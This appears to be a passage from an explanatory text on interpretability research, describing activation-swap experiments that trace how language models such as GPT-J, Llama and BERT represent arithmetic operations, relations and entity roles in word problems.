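At layer 0 the swap has no effect in a model such as Llama, because both question marks have the same vector. At the top layer it always produces 17, because the next word depends only on that vector. If the answer stays 7 for swaps up to layer 12 and becomes 17 from layer 14 onwards, then by layer 14 the question mark's vector contains whatever makes the model add instead of subtract.

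The state could have carried either the operation or the finished answer, since 17 is also B's own answer. A donor with different numbers, such as "Mia has 9 apples and picks 4 more. How many does she have?", can distinguish the two. If its state makes the model answer 17, the state carried the operation, and the model applied it to A's numbers. If the model answers 13, the state also carried the donor's numbers or its result. The layers whose states produce 17 represent the operation separately from the answer.

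Swapping in a state from C tests whether the layer encodes the story. A and C both have the answer 7, so the model must also give a unit for the output to show a change. D is the most informative donor because it differs from A in both story and problem structure.

| State copied into A from | If it carries only the operation | If it carries only the story | If it carries both |
|---|---|---|---|
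| B (apples, addition) | 17 apples | 7 apples | 17 apples |
| C (tank, subtraction) | 7 apples | 7 litres | 7 litres |
| D (tank, addition) | 17 apples | 7 litres | 17 litres |

If D gives "17 apples" at one layer and "7 litres" at another, story and structure can change independently. A unit that stays "apples" is weaker evidence than one that changes, because the model can still copy the word from elsewhere in A's text.

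A swap can also create a combination of states that no real text would produce. Here, the state at the question mark would encode addition while the state at "eats" still encoded a decrease. One way to check for this problem is to copy the state from another subtraction problem about apples with the same numbers, which should leave the answer at 7. If this swap also disrupts the answer, the mismatch between states is causing part of the disruption.

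### Causal mediation in arithmetic prompts

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) used swaps to trace simple calculations through GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. The prompts were questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" Each swap copied the output of one attention or feed-forward part at one token, rather than a whole hidden state.

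If r is the donor's result and r′ the original one, P the normal probability and P* the probability after the swap, the indirect effect is

½ [ (P*(r) - P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) - P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

For example, if the probability of the donor's result rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and that of the original falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the effect is (2 + 0.6)/2 = 1.3.

Swaps between questions with different numbers had large effects in three places: the first layer's feed-forward part at the number tokens, the attention parts of layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the feed-forward parts around layer 20 at the last token. Stolfo and colleagues infer that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the later feed-forward parts produce the result.

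To check this, they swapped activations between questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In the first experiment, the feed-forward parts in the upper half of the model at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total feed-forward effect (on a logarithmic scale). With the result held constant, their share fell to 4.4%. It fell similarly in Pythia 2.8B (from 43.2% to 5.8%) and LLaMA 7B (from 36.1% to 7.5%). These parts evidently affect the result itself. The attention parts had their largest effects in much the same layers whether or not the result was held constant.

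The researchers also kept the numbers and changed the operator, which is closer to swapping B into A. The effects appeared early at the operator's token and then in the same places at the last token. However, changing "plus" to "times" nearly always changes the result too, and the control with equal results covered only changes of numbers, so the late effects could come from the operator or from the result.

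Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia's feed-forward parts in the middle-to-late layers had little effect at the last token on questions with three numbers. After they fine-tuned the model on such questions, the upper half's share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. Fine-tuning can therefore change where a calculation takes place. All the prompts stated the operation explicitly, and the researchers left word problems to future work.

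### Concept vectors and function vectors

The parts of a model that group texts by an abstract relation can differ from the parts that produce its answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Each prompt gave solved examples of a relation, such as hot → cold and big → small for antonyms, followed by a new word. Some prompts were open questions in English, some were in another language, and some were multiple-choice.

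A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. To find these heads, the researchers disrupted the examples in the prompt, restored one head's normal output, and measured how much the correct answer's probability recovered. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the three heads that best encode the relation itself. To find these, the researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to look for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats.

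Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for all the multiple-choice prompts clustered together, even when their relations differed.

The researchers then added each vector to the hidden states while a model processed examples that mixed antonyms with translations. Concept vectors made antonyms more likely, and worked best at layer 14 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 31 of 80 in the 70B model. But without examples in the prompt, they produced the right answer only 14% of the time in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model, compared with 50% and 58% for function vectors. Concept vectors also worked best at ten times their normal size, which may push the hidden states well outside their usual range.

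No such vector emerged for "previous" and "next". The best head's correlation with these relations was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words. Yet the 70B model correctly answered 98% of questions about what comes before or after an item in a familiar list. A model can evidently get the right answers without a format-independent vector for the relation, or at least without one that RSA can detect. Low similarity between A and C would therefore not show that a model fails to subtract.

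*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a follow-up with seven relations and two additional Qwen 2.5 models, found almost no overlap between the two sets of heads. In all four models, the two rankings shared no heads in their top five and at most four in their top 20. One test in Llama 3.1 70B used the word "salty", for which the French translation was normally more likely (49%) than "sweet" (2%).

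| Vector added | Taken from English open questions | Taken from multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56 points | opening bracket +53 points |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly made the model reproduce their format, whereas the concept vector still made it produce the antonym. The attention heads behind the two vectors lie at similar depths, so describing a layer as a whole would hide this difference. Some heads could make a layer's vectors group problems by structure while the answer depends mostly on other heads.

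Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may recognise the relation and pass it on, or may be a backup that normally has little effect. Testing one head at a time can't easily settle this, because a head looks unimportant if another can take over. In a related study of images, *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models matched objects in early layers and relations in later ones. Disabling the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but left it 100% accurate when it reasoned in writing.

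### Separating relations from names

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) give the clearest evidence that a model can represent a structure separately from the entities it connects. They tested 11 decoder-only models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings that included family trees and age comparisons. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities and asked about them.

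In one experiment, the original prompt says that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. The donor prompt says the same about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the first mention of Beth with those of Eve, at every layer. The model then named Alice as Eve's mother and treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the text still said that Carol was Beth's. If Eve's states had contained the fact "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy instead of Alice. This suggests that the states combine a name with a role in the whole structure.

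Models appear to represent a name in a role as a simple sum of the two. Qin and colleagues recorded a model's states for the same name in two different roles and subtracted one set from the other, which cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. They then added this difference to one person's states in a new prompt and subtracted it from another's. In most settings and models, the answers changed as if the two people had exchanged roles.

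The toy layer has the same additive form. Subtracting D from C gives (-10, 1) - (-10, -1) = (0, 2), and adding this to B = (10, -1) gives (10, 1), which is A. If real hidden states behave this way, adding the difference between the states of two tank problems to the state of an addition problem about apples should turn it into the state of a subtraction problem about apples.

Another swap tested whether the models combine relationships as they read. They mostly seemed to store each relationship separately and combine them when a question required it, with some exceptions in family trees. So in a problem with several steps, like the one about Frank's mowing money, it may be that no layer holds the whole equation before the model reads the question. Ye and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, but for a model trained only on synthetic problems.

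The researchers also edited a few of the stored keys and values that attention uses to look up names. Afterwards, Gemma 3 27B still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. No consistent text could put a model in this state, yet the answers changed exactly as predicted, which is hard to attribute to general damage from the edits.

These experiments changed all layers at once. This prevented information from lower layers from restoring the original state higher up, but it also means the swaps can't show at which layer the structure arises. The keys and values that mattered for names were spread widely across the layers. The main swaps changed only the names. Replacing Beth with Eve is like replacing Mia with Leo in problem A, whereas moving from A to C changes the whole story.

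### The missing test on BERT

None of these studies intervened on BERT while it solved word problems. Elazar and colleagues used BERT but erased information about grammar and named entities. The word-problem interventions by Qu and Gomes and by Cheng and colleagues used decoder-only models, so Li and colleagues' causal claim about wording in BERT's lower layers remains untested.

Their solver would be easy to test because its decoder starts from the top [CLS] vector. The two SVAMP problems about Jack and Mary's pens contain the same words, but the first needs subtraction and the second needs addition. A researcher could copy [CLS] from the second problem into the first at each layer and see at which layers this changes the decoder's first symbol from minus to plus. To test the claim about wording, the researcher could replace the lower-layer states of "apples" with those of another noun and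 check whether the equation changes.

Pretrained BERT can't write equations, but it can fill in a masked word. Both pen problems could end with "Jack now has [MASK] pens than before", where the correct word is "fewer" in one and "more" in the other. Copying the mask's hidden state from one version to the other at each layer would show the layer at which that state starts to determine BERT's choice. If BERT can complete both sentences correctly, this would test its use of problem structure without training it on equations.
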